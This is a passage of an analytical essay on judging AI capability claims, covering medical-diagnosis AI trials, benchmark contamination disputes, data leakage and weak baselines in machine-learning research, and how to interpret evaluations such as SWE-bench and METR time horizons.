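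This answers the objection that language models are good only at tidy published puzzles. It doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms, because all 76 patients were ill enough to be admitted. The doctors also had only the text, whereas a doctor in the department can see how ill someone looks. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff mainly have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next, which an accurate diagnosis does not settle.

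Some of the study's other results are less impressive than they look. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, o1-preview, an early version of the model, scored 97%, while doctors in an earlier study scored 74%. With so few cases, the difference was not statistically significant. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model scored 89% and the doctors 34%, which was a significant difference. But the model was no better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions that nobody should miss.

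Google has tested its own system, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), with actors who play patients from a script. In the first study, Tu and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors and AMIE hold text conversations with actors across 159 scenarios. Saab and colleagues later added skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, and Liévin and colleagues added return visits. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, went a step further with MIRA, a program that works inside a copy of a hospital record system, where it can take a history, order tests, prescribe drugs and schedule operations. The comment in *Nature Medicine* gives these results:

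| Study | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu (AMIE) | Correct first diagnosis | 66% | 78% |
| Saab (AMIE) | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin (AMIE) | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Ferber (MIRA) | Correct diagnosis, 311 emergency cases | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The AI won every comparison, and its lead in diagnosis was usually between 10 and 15 points. But the tests somewhat favoured it. The doctors in the AMIE studies were not used to seeing patients by text chat, which is how a chatbot always works. MIRA's cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries once they know the diagnosis, so they may emphasise the symptoms that turned out to matter. According to Nature Asia, AMIE's developers say it needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

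A model with a high average score can also give dangerous advice. The same comment cites the NOHARM benchmark, which uses 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. Across 31 language models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's scores on medical knowledge tests were only a moderate guide to its safety.

### Doctors and patients with a model to help them

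The model worked alone in all of these tests. In practice, a doctor or patient reads its answer and decides what to do, and much of the model's advantage can disappear at that point.

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases. Doctors with their usual resources scored 74%, doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 could have scored far higher by copying its answers, so they must often have failed to get its best answers or not believed them. GPT-4 helped more in a second trial by the same group, which gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment decisions. Doctors who could use GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone.

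Members of the public using language models were much worse at identifying medical conditions than the models alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group did significantly better. Model users and the control group were about equally good at choosing what to do next, and most people in both groups chose wrongly.

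Bean and colleagues found that many people described only some of their symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and in nine of those the missing details never came up. People also overlooked good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

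When the researchers replaced the human users with simulated ones, the models scored better, and those scores were only weakly related to the results with people. This is a reason to be cautious about any test with a simulated patient, including Microsoft's, because a gatekeeper that answers every question accurately and in clinical language is much easier to interview than a frightened person. However, the participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old now, and a newer one may be better at asking for what the user has left out.

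### Fewer errors but similar outcomes in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised internship and often have no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice, or red for an alert that the officer must read before continuing.

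*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result.

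A mostly academic team, with three members from Penda, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, one of the first to test whether generative AI improves patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%).

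The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more.

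A rough calculation shows why the trial could not be more precise. With about 4,700 patients in each group, a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 15 would mean about 94 failures without AI and 70 with it. The expected random variation in that difference is

√(94 + 70) ≈ 13

so a real fall of 24 would be less than twice the noise, and a trial of this size would often miss it. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit within two weeks, but it cannot exclude a small one.

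The officers' records did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were significantly more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. Part of this may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the software prompts officers for missing details. Antibiotic use did not clearly improve, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. Penda already had unusually good quality control, so the same tool might help more in a weaker clinic.

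Clinical officers often made poor use of the advice. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered the officer's choice justified in only 28%. Following the advice more often would not necessarily help. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes another analysis of Kenyan clinics, in which clinicians who acted on suggestions were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a helpful one.

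Individual patients have clearly benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining a baby and, prompted by AI Consult, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. Such cases are rare enough that they could matter greatly to a few families without visibly changing the average for 9,691 patients.

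### The dispute over contaminated benchmarks

Penda uses a general-purpose model, but many American doctors prefer products made for medicine. OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, estimates that 40% of physicians use it. In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI.

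OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, and its main charge was contamination. Two of the three tests, MedQA and HealthBench, are public, so the general models could have seen the questions and answers in training. The journal's reviewers had already raised this. They had also objected that OpenAI wrote HealthBench, that an OpenAI model did all the marking in the first draft, and that another OpenAI model scored highest. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single marker with a panel of models from three companies and conceded that they could not rule out contamination.

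They also added a third test that is much harder to fault on these grounds. It used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, had asked during ordinary work and that had never been public. Twelve doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system produced them. The general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, and all twelve doctors ranked the general models higher. No system gave significantly more harmful answers than the others.

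The comparison may still have favoured the general models. The clinicians had typed the questions into a version of GPT, and people tend to bring a tool the kind of question it handles well. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, says that overall rankings reward fluent, conversational answers. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, but it had the opposite bias. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, the preprint's questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform, and the company helped run the study and paid the doctors who scored the answers.

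OpenEvidence also alleged a hidden conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. The company's complaint about benchmarks is less persuasive because, as Kucharski points out, it had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier.

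Contamination does not explain Microsoft's results or those of Brodeur and colleagues. A model that had memorised published cases should do much worse on cases published after its training data ended. At Microsoft, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest cases, most of which were too recent for the models to have seen, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. These were also the only cases the 21 doctors attempted. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 79.8% of older journal cases and 73.5% of newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

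Badly designed tests can also make AI look worse. Early in 2026 a study reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the researchers had made the model choose one option after a single message, and that about 85% of the failures came from one scenario. When OpenAI allowed free responses, the model's replies included requests for more information in over 80% of the apparent failures. That is not the same as sending someone to hospital, but a group at Macquarie University also concluded that the 52% figure depended heavily on the test's format.

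Prasad (2026), in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, dismisses the product comparison as obsolete because the researchers last tested the products four months before publication. That delay is a good reason not to choose a product by the ranking, but it is a weaker objection to the studies by Bean and Agweyu, because the difficulty there came partly from how people used the advice.

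### The 2025 announcement in December 2026

King and Nori wrote that AI's clinical reasoning exceeded that of any individual physician in many respects. Later studies mostly support this claim for diagnosis from written information, though they found a smaller advantage for AI than Microsoft did. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in a third of emergency patients, which was fewer than the two doctors missed but far too many to call it superintelligence.

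Microsoft's claim about cost remains untested, because no real patient has had the tests that MAI-DxO would order and no hospital has paid for them. Microsoft also suggested that AI could help patients manage routine care themselves. Bean and colleagues' results are evidence against this for 2024 models, and nobody has shown that current models do better with ordinary users.

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla went further than Microsoft, arguing in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors can, even doctors who use AI. The trials by Goh and colleagues give this some support, since doctors using GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-4 alone. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that most of the evidence concerns steps such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that medicine has often improved such steps without making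 patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as an example, but that trial tested advice to clinicians, so it does not show how AI would do without them.

### The four checks

For MAI-DxO and the other language models that diagnose patients, the position in December 2026 is:

1. Reproduced by outsiders: not passed for MAI-DxO, which Microsoft announced without releasing either the program or its test. Passed for the broader finding that language models can outscore doctors on written cases.
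2. Holds on new cases: partly passed. The o1 model beat two doctors on real emergency records, but from only one hospital. Not passed for patients with minor complaints or none, whom these tests left out.
3. Used by specialists: not passed for MAI-DxO. Partly passed for language models in general, which many doctors use to look things up and some use for a second opinion on difficult cases.
4. Promised effect seen: passed for solving difficult published cases more often than unaided generalists. Not passed for lower costs or better health, since the Kenyan trial found better records but no clear reduction in treatment failure.

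## Which signs separated lasting results from overclaims

When Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a careful reader could already see that the doctors in the comparison had worked without colleagues or reference books. Most of the other announcements also had strengths or weaknesses that readers could notice before any later test. The table lists seven such signs. It has eleven rows for the nine cases because two of the cases, mathematics and treatment advice with hospital alerts, include two announcements each.

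A test is blind if outsiders set the problems and the developers could not know the answers. A baseline is strong if it includes the best existing method, or experts working in their usual way. "Open" means that outsiders could get the program, list or proof that the announcement described, and "quick to check" means that they could check a single result within days. A claim is narrow if it covers only what was tested. "Wide use" means that many organisations adopted the product before anyone independent had published a large test of it.

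| Announcement | Checks passed by December 2026 | Blind test | Strong baseline | Open | Cheap | Narrow | Leading journal | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a top Go professional (2016) | All, in ordinary play | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold2 solves protein structure prediction (2020) | All, for single proteins | Yes | Yes | Later | No | Yes | Later | No |
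| GraphCast is the most accurate ten-day forecasting system (2023) | All, for average accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | All | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Watson for Oncology finds new approaches to treatment (about 2014) | 2 partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI will soon outperform radiologists, so stop training them (2016) | 3 for assistance; 1, 2 and 4 partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
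| Epic's model warns hospitals of sepsis (2018) | 3 and 4 partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaChip equals or beats human chip designers (2021) | 3, at Google | No | No | Later | No | No | Yes | No |
| GNoME and the A-Lab find new materials (2023) | 2 and 3 partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 solves ten open Erdős problems (2025) | None | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
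| MAI-DxO is a step to medical superintelligence (2025) | 4 for published cases; 2 partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Rows sorted correctly** | | 10 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The main claims about AlphaGo, AlphaFold2, GraphCast and the Riemann hypothesis held up. The other seven did not, although Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Microsoft's claim were partly right. A sign is correct for a row if it was present for a claim that held up or absent for one that did not. "Later" counts as absent. Calling every announcement an overclaim would get seven rows right, so a useful sign has to get more than seven right.

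### Blind tests and strong baselines

The blind-test sign is wrong in only one row, GraphCast. Its developers ran their own test, on weather from 2018, but ECMWF was soon scoring the program on live forecasts, so the lack of a blind test was a reason to wait a few months. Buyers of Watson for Oncology could not expect a similar test soon. The blind comparison in Bangkok appeared in 2021, about seven years after IBM began selling the product.

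The baseline sign classifies every row correctly. GraphCast had to beat ECMWF's best single forecast, and AlphaFold2 had to beat David Baker's group. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof to compare with, so nobody could have chosen a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funding agencies set more challenges of this kind, in which the problem is unsolved or extremely tedious to solve with existing methods, people can verify an answer, and the field agrees that an answer would be valuable.

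However, the table's perfect score overstates how well readers could have judged these results at the time. In 2021 many would have thought Google's own engineers a strong baseline for AlphaChip. The table has "no" because the paper left out the leading commercial programs, and a reader who knew little about chip design would probably not have noticed. Such a reader can more easily check who held the answers than whether a baseline is weak.

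### Openness, cheap checks and narrow claims

Openness scores only seven because it did not always separate lasting results from overclaims. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but the result lasted because others could rebuild the program from the published papers. GNoME's list of predicted crystals was public from the start, but many of the crystals on it were doubtful.

Openness affected how quickly people found errors. Chemists checked GNoME's list of materials and published their objections the next year, while researchers are still arguing about AlphaChip after five years. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) reports attempts to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies, eight of which were abandoned because the data or hardware was unavailable. Shared code helped with the others even when it was badly documented or incomplete. Poorly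 documented data was a bigger obstacle than poorly documented code.

Overclaims are exposed sooner when results are easy to check. OpenAI's false claim about solving ten Erdős problems did not last long, because Thomas Bloom could see from the references that other people had already solved them. AlphaFold2's predictions were harder to check, since each one required a slow and expensive experiment. CASP, the protein structure prediction competition, got around this by using structures that laboratories were already determining for their own reasons. Other fields with expensive tests could also check predictions against experiments that are already under way.

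The narrow-claim sign classifies ten rows correctly, partly because an overclaim is by definition wider than its test. It is still useful because a reader needs only the announcement and the paper to apply it. A strict reader could object to "mastering" in the title of AlphaGo's paper and to DeepMind's description of AlphaFold as a solution to the protein folding problem. Coding both claims as too wide would reduce the score to eight.

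### Journals and customers

*Nature* published papers on AlphaGo, AlphaFold2, GNoME, the A-Lab and AlphaChip, but the main claims of only two of the five held up, so the journal sign is little help in choosing between two *Nature* papers. The Riemann proof came out without a journal paper. Judging by publication in a leading journal gives the right answer in seven rows of the table, but five of those are overclaims that reached the public without such a paper.

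Peer reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so they can easily miss faults in the data. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper that *Nature* published in 2020. Other researchers had cited it more than 600 times before anyone discovered that test information had leaked into training.

Wide use does worst, with five. Only Watson and the Epic sepsis model were widely used, and both disappointed. Scientists can also adopt a method for reasons unrelated to how well it works. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy admits that he switched to AI in 2018 mainly for the salary, job prospects and prestige. He first tried a popular kind of neural network for solving the equations of physics, and it failed on quite simple examples. The paper that introduced the method has about 14,000 citations, although researchers now widely accept that the method generally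 cannot compete with standard solvers on ordinary problems.

Adoption is better evidence when users soon find out whether a product works and can easily stop using it, as ECMWF could with GraphCast. A crystallographer who starts from an AlphaFold prediction can likewise see whether it fits the X-ray data.

### Data leakage in ordinary research

Eleven announcements are a small sample, but reviewers have looked for some of the same faults in hundreds of ordinary papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of data leakage and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The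 list includes only reviews that found errors, so it cannot be used to estimate how common errors are in science as a whole.

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four studies which had reported that complex machine learning predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

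The size of the error depends on the type of leakage. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) introduced one fault at a time into tests on 2,047 public datasets. Textbooks warn against using the whole dataset, including the test cases, to put measurements on a common scale, but this and similar slips changed the area under the curve (AUC) by no more than 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average. A smaller experiment in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found average gains of 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points from three common faults and no significant gain from two others.

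Leakage can inflate accuracy far more when each person supplies many samples. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long. If pieces from the same person end up in both the training data and the test, a program can score well by recognising the person. Of the 99 evaluations described clearly enough to judge, 74 had leakage of this or a related kind. The median accuracy of those 74 was 97%, compared with 86% for the other 25. In Racz and Csukly's own experiment on recordings from 28 people, accuracy fell from 97% to 65% when they put all of each person's pieces in either the training data or the test. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites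 a similar fall, from 94% to 66%, for brain scans.

Comparing studies that have data leakage with studies that don't can mislead, because the studies also differ in other ways. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) found that, across 19 studies, accuracy averaged 95.5% where leakage was high and 80.2% where there was none. But when the researchers gave four models the measurements that define the disease, accuracy rose by only 1 to 8 points. Those models already scored above 92%, which left little room to improve, so neither this increase nor the 15-point gap between studies is a reliable estimate of leakage's usual effect.

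Research on autism gives some support to treating blind testing as a sign of a lasting result. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, examined a program with a reported accuracy of 0.999. Most of its success came from questionnaires in which the label was whether the total score exceeded a cutoff. After they closed this and four other leaks, accuracy fell to 0.632, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Studies that add questionnaires to brain scans often report accuracy of 95% or more. In a blind contest using scans, the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at a site added afterwards.

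Correcting for leakage does not always overturn a finding. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) rechecked a claim that brain scans predict the success of depression treatment better than ordinary clinical information does. At least 20 of the scan studies, or 45%, appeared to have leakage. Without those studies, the scans still did better, but by a smaller and less certain margin.

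Practice may also be improving. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rates 85 of 91 recent studies as having a low risk of leakage. However, those ratings rely on what the papers reported, and the civil war studies had also looked sound as published.

### Weak baselines in ordinary research

McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 79% of the papers that claimed machine learning solved fluid equations faster. Negative results are also scarce in this field. In a random sample of abstracts that mentioned results, 220 of 232 gave only positive ones. Readers therefore see a method's successes without knowing how often it failed.

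Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, looked for the same problem in engineering software that decides where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible. The published timings for one learned program implied that it was 134 times as fast as the standard method. Yang and Wang made the comparison fairer in three steps:

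| Comparison | Advantage of the learned program |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134 times |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 79 times |
| Efficient version of the same standard method | 19 times |
| Standard method stopped once its design was as stiff | 3.5 times |

The researchers chose the stopping point for the last comparison after seeing the results, and that choice favours the standard method. The learned program was still faster. Of six other learned methods, two kept their full advantage, one kept a smaller advantage, one did worse than its baseline, and two could not be compared fairly. A weak baseline is a reason to doubt the size of a gain, but there may still be a gain.

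The computing time needed for training can matter even more. If the training data take N runs of the standard solver, each later use of the learned program saves at most one run, so people must use it more than N times before it saves time overall. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a well-known program was 440 times as fast per use but only about 1.5 times as fast from start to finish.

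All these surveys support asking about leakage and baselines. But they measured faults in papers, and most did not follow the findings for years to see which lasted.

### Dismissals that failed

Critics can spot a weak baseline, or a claim wider than its test, without waiting for later evidence. In November 2019, Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticised reports that a neural network had solved the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under each other's gravity, 100 million times faster than before. They pointed out in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* that the network handled only three equal masses starting from rest. An expert also told them that modern simulators were much faster than the one in the comparison.

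Marcus and Davis concluded from two papers about planetary motion that neural networks "in anything like their current form" could not replace the sophisticated tools of science. A year later AlphaFold2 beat every other method of predicting protein structures, and by 2025 ECMWF was issuing weather forecasts from a neural network. Marcus and Davis were right that such programs would supplement existing tools, since biologists still do experiments and ECMWF still runs its physics model. But two papers were far too little evidence for a conclusion about all of science.

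The clearest failed dismissals were in mathematics. Olson took OpenAI's Erdős blunder as a bad sign for the company's future progress, but the unit distance result contradicted this within seven months. The blunder was good evidence about Weil's announcement but very weak evidence about what the company's next models would do. In spring 2025, McGreivy called major breakthroughs in advanced AI unlikely, and the 2026 proofs count against that forecast. His doubts about specialised programs for solving equations have held up better, as Huang and colleagues' results show.

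The A-Lab's critics were partly right. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* described the claims as "quickly debunked" and repeated the charge that the team had misidentified most of the robot's 41 products. The team's 2026 correction upheld most of the identifications, but the objection about novelty still holds.

### Why a verdict needs a date

Less than three months after Weil's false statement about GPT-5, a newer model solved an open Erdős problem. The statement is still false, but anyone who cited it in 2026 to show that AI could not do original mathematics was relying on old evidence. Epic's revised sepsis model did much better than the original, so a hospital needs to know which version a study tested.

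Later evidence can also make a verdict less favourable. Until researchers found the cyclic attack, there was little reason in KataGo's results to qualify the word "superhuman". The verdict on the A-Lab has changed twice, first against the team and then partly in its favour.

### The limits of nine famous cases

Hindsight explains the baseline sign's perfect score better than luck does. Marking four of the eleven rows at random would have only a 1 in 330 chance of picking exactly the four claims that held up. But anyone who fills in such a table now knows how the cases turned out, and can easily judge a baseline more harshly when the result later failed. Changing two or three debatable entries would alter the ranking of the signs.

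The signs also tend to occur together. The columns for blind tests and narrow claims are identical in all eleven rows, so the table cannot show which matters more. Both may depend on the field. Go, protein structure and mathematics have clear right answers, which make it easier to set a blind test and state a precise claim. If those results lasted because of the clear right answers, adding a blind test to a cancer program would expose its faults but not improve its advice.

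The rows are not independent either. Google or DeepMind was involved in five of them, three that held up and two that did not. All nine cases are famous, and the signs might work differently for the many forgotten announcements.

### What a fair study would record in advance

A fair study would start before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers would set a rule for collecting announcements, such as including every claim to beat experts published in one year by a fixed list of companies and journals. They would save the exact wording and write down how to recognise each sign. For each announcement, they would decide what later evidence would show that it passed each of the four checks, and on what date they would judge it.

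At least two people should record the signs separately, because judgements differ. In their own review of 28 published speed comparisons, Yang and Wang counted 11 that lacked evidence of equal design quality, but the language models they asked counted 8. The study should also collect dismissals by the same rule, with a deadline for each, so that sceptics face the same test as companies.

The researchers should publish their own predictions too. Roth wrote down the expected results of 13 experiments beforehand, and 10 came out as predicted. These predictions would have been more convincing if he had registered them with an outside body. McGreivy and Hakim suggest going further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

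Such a study would need far more than nine cases. Suppose that 70% of claims with a certain sign hold up, compared with 40% of those without it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of announcements needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.4)² ≈ 39

Testing a single sign would therefore require about 80 announcements, and separating signs that usually occur together would require more. Collecting them might take only a year or two at the current rate of announcements, but judging whether the results lasted would take much longer.

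## What the record implies for reading capability evaluations

People who have to decide whether to release, buy or restrict an AI system cannot wait years for such a study. They use capability evaluations, tests meant to show what a system can do. Anyone who takes a high score as proof that AI can do some kind of work is relying on four inferences:

1. The score is honest. The system had not seen the answers, and the marking was correct.
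2. The test cases represent the task, including its awkward cases.
3. The task represents the job.
4. People and institutions will turn the ability into results.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. In Kenya, for example, GPT-4o's warnings were mostly sound, but clinical officers often did not follow them, and patients did about as well without the warnings.

The inference from task to job is risky because most jobs string many tasks together. Suppose that settling an insurance claim takes 20 steps and a program gets each step right 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the claim and mistakes are independent, the share of claims it settles correctly is

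0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To settle 95% of claims correctly, the program would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. Real work often requires less accuracy at each step. If the program notices and repairs half its mistakes, it is in effect right 97.5% of the time at each step and settles 60% of claims correctly. Mistakes also tend to cluster, which leaves more claims with none. For example, a program that misreads one policy may get six steps wrong on that claim and none on the next.

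### Three tests whose verdicts changed

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English news translations had reached "human parity". In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the machine's translations and those they gave a professional's. A system can meet that definition because the test is too small or noisy to detect a real difference. Hassan and colleagues warned that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects.

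Microsoft's raters had judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the same machine and human translations, shown as single sentences and as whole articles. When the translators judged accuracy on single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the human translation 104 times out of 178, a statistically significant result. In one six-sentence article, the machine translation used three different names for the same phone app, an error that nobody can see in a single sentence. Judging single sentences was only part of the problem, because raters who saw only the English text preferred the human version even sentence by sentence. *Attaining the Unattainable?*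 (2018) also found faults in Microsoft's test data.

Machine translation has since overtaken many of the human translations used as baselines, even on whole documents. In 2025, the human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs at WMT, the field's annual contest (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). But the human translations vary in quality. For the contests of 2022 to 2024, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. So the machines have beaten the translations that the organisers commissioned, which may be well short of the best a translator can do. For 2026, WMT (2026) said that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected, which makes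 it harder to compare machines with unaided translators.

GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depended on which candidates it was compared with. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, argued that this percentile was based on a February sitting, which attracts many people who failed the previous July. The same score was below the 69th percentile of July candidates and at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays. Martínez also questioned how the essays were marked.

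GPT-4's bar exam score was a pass regardless of which test-takers it is compared with, and models have improved greatly since, so its percentile no longer matters much. The exam gives candidates all the facts they need, whereas a client may leave some out, as many people did when they described medical symptoms to a chatbot.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of its faulty tests and leaked answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one failed. More than a third of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that were too strict in this way. Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official fix when given only the problem's identification number.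 GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a later version of the software, which had introduced the parameter that the tests required.

Because the two faults pulled in opposite directions, nobody could correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Even code that legitimately passed the tests was not always good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. FrontierCode 2.0, which the AI coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades a change on whether a maintainer would accept it into the project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a best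 score of 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. On this demanding test, AI can thus write acceptable changes to real projects about half the time. That is much more useful than passing faulty tests, but someone still has to identify the changes that a maintainer would reject.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes on half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27 hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

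Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from picking out a file to about eight hours of research engineering or more, and ran the models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve of this form to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

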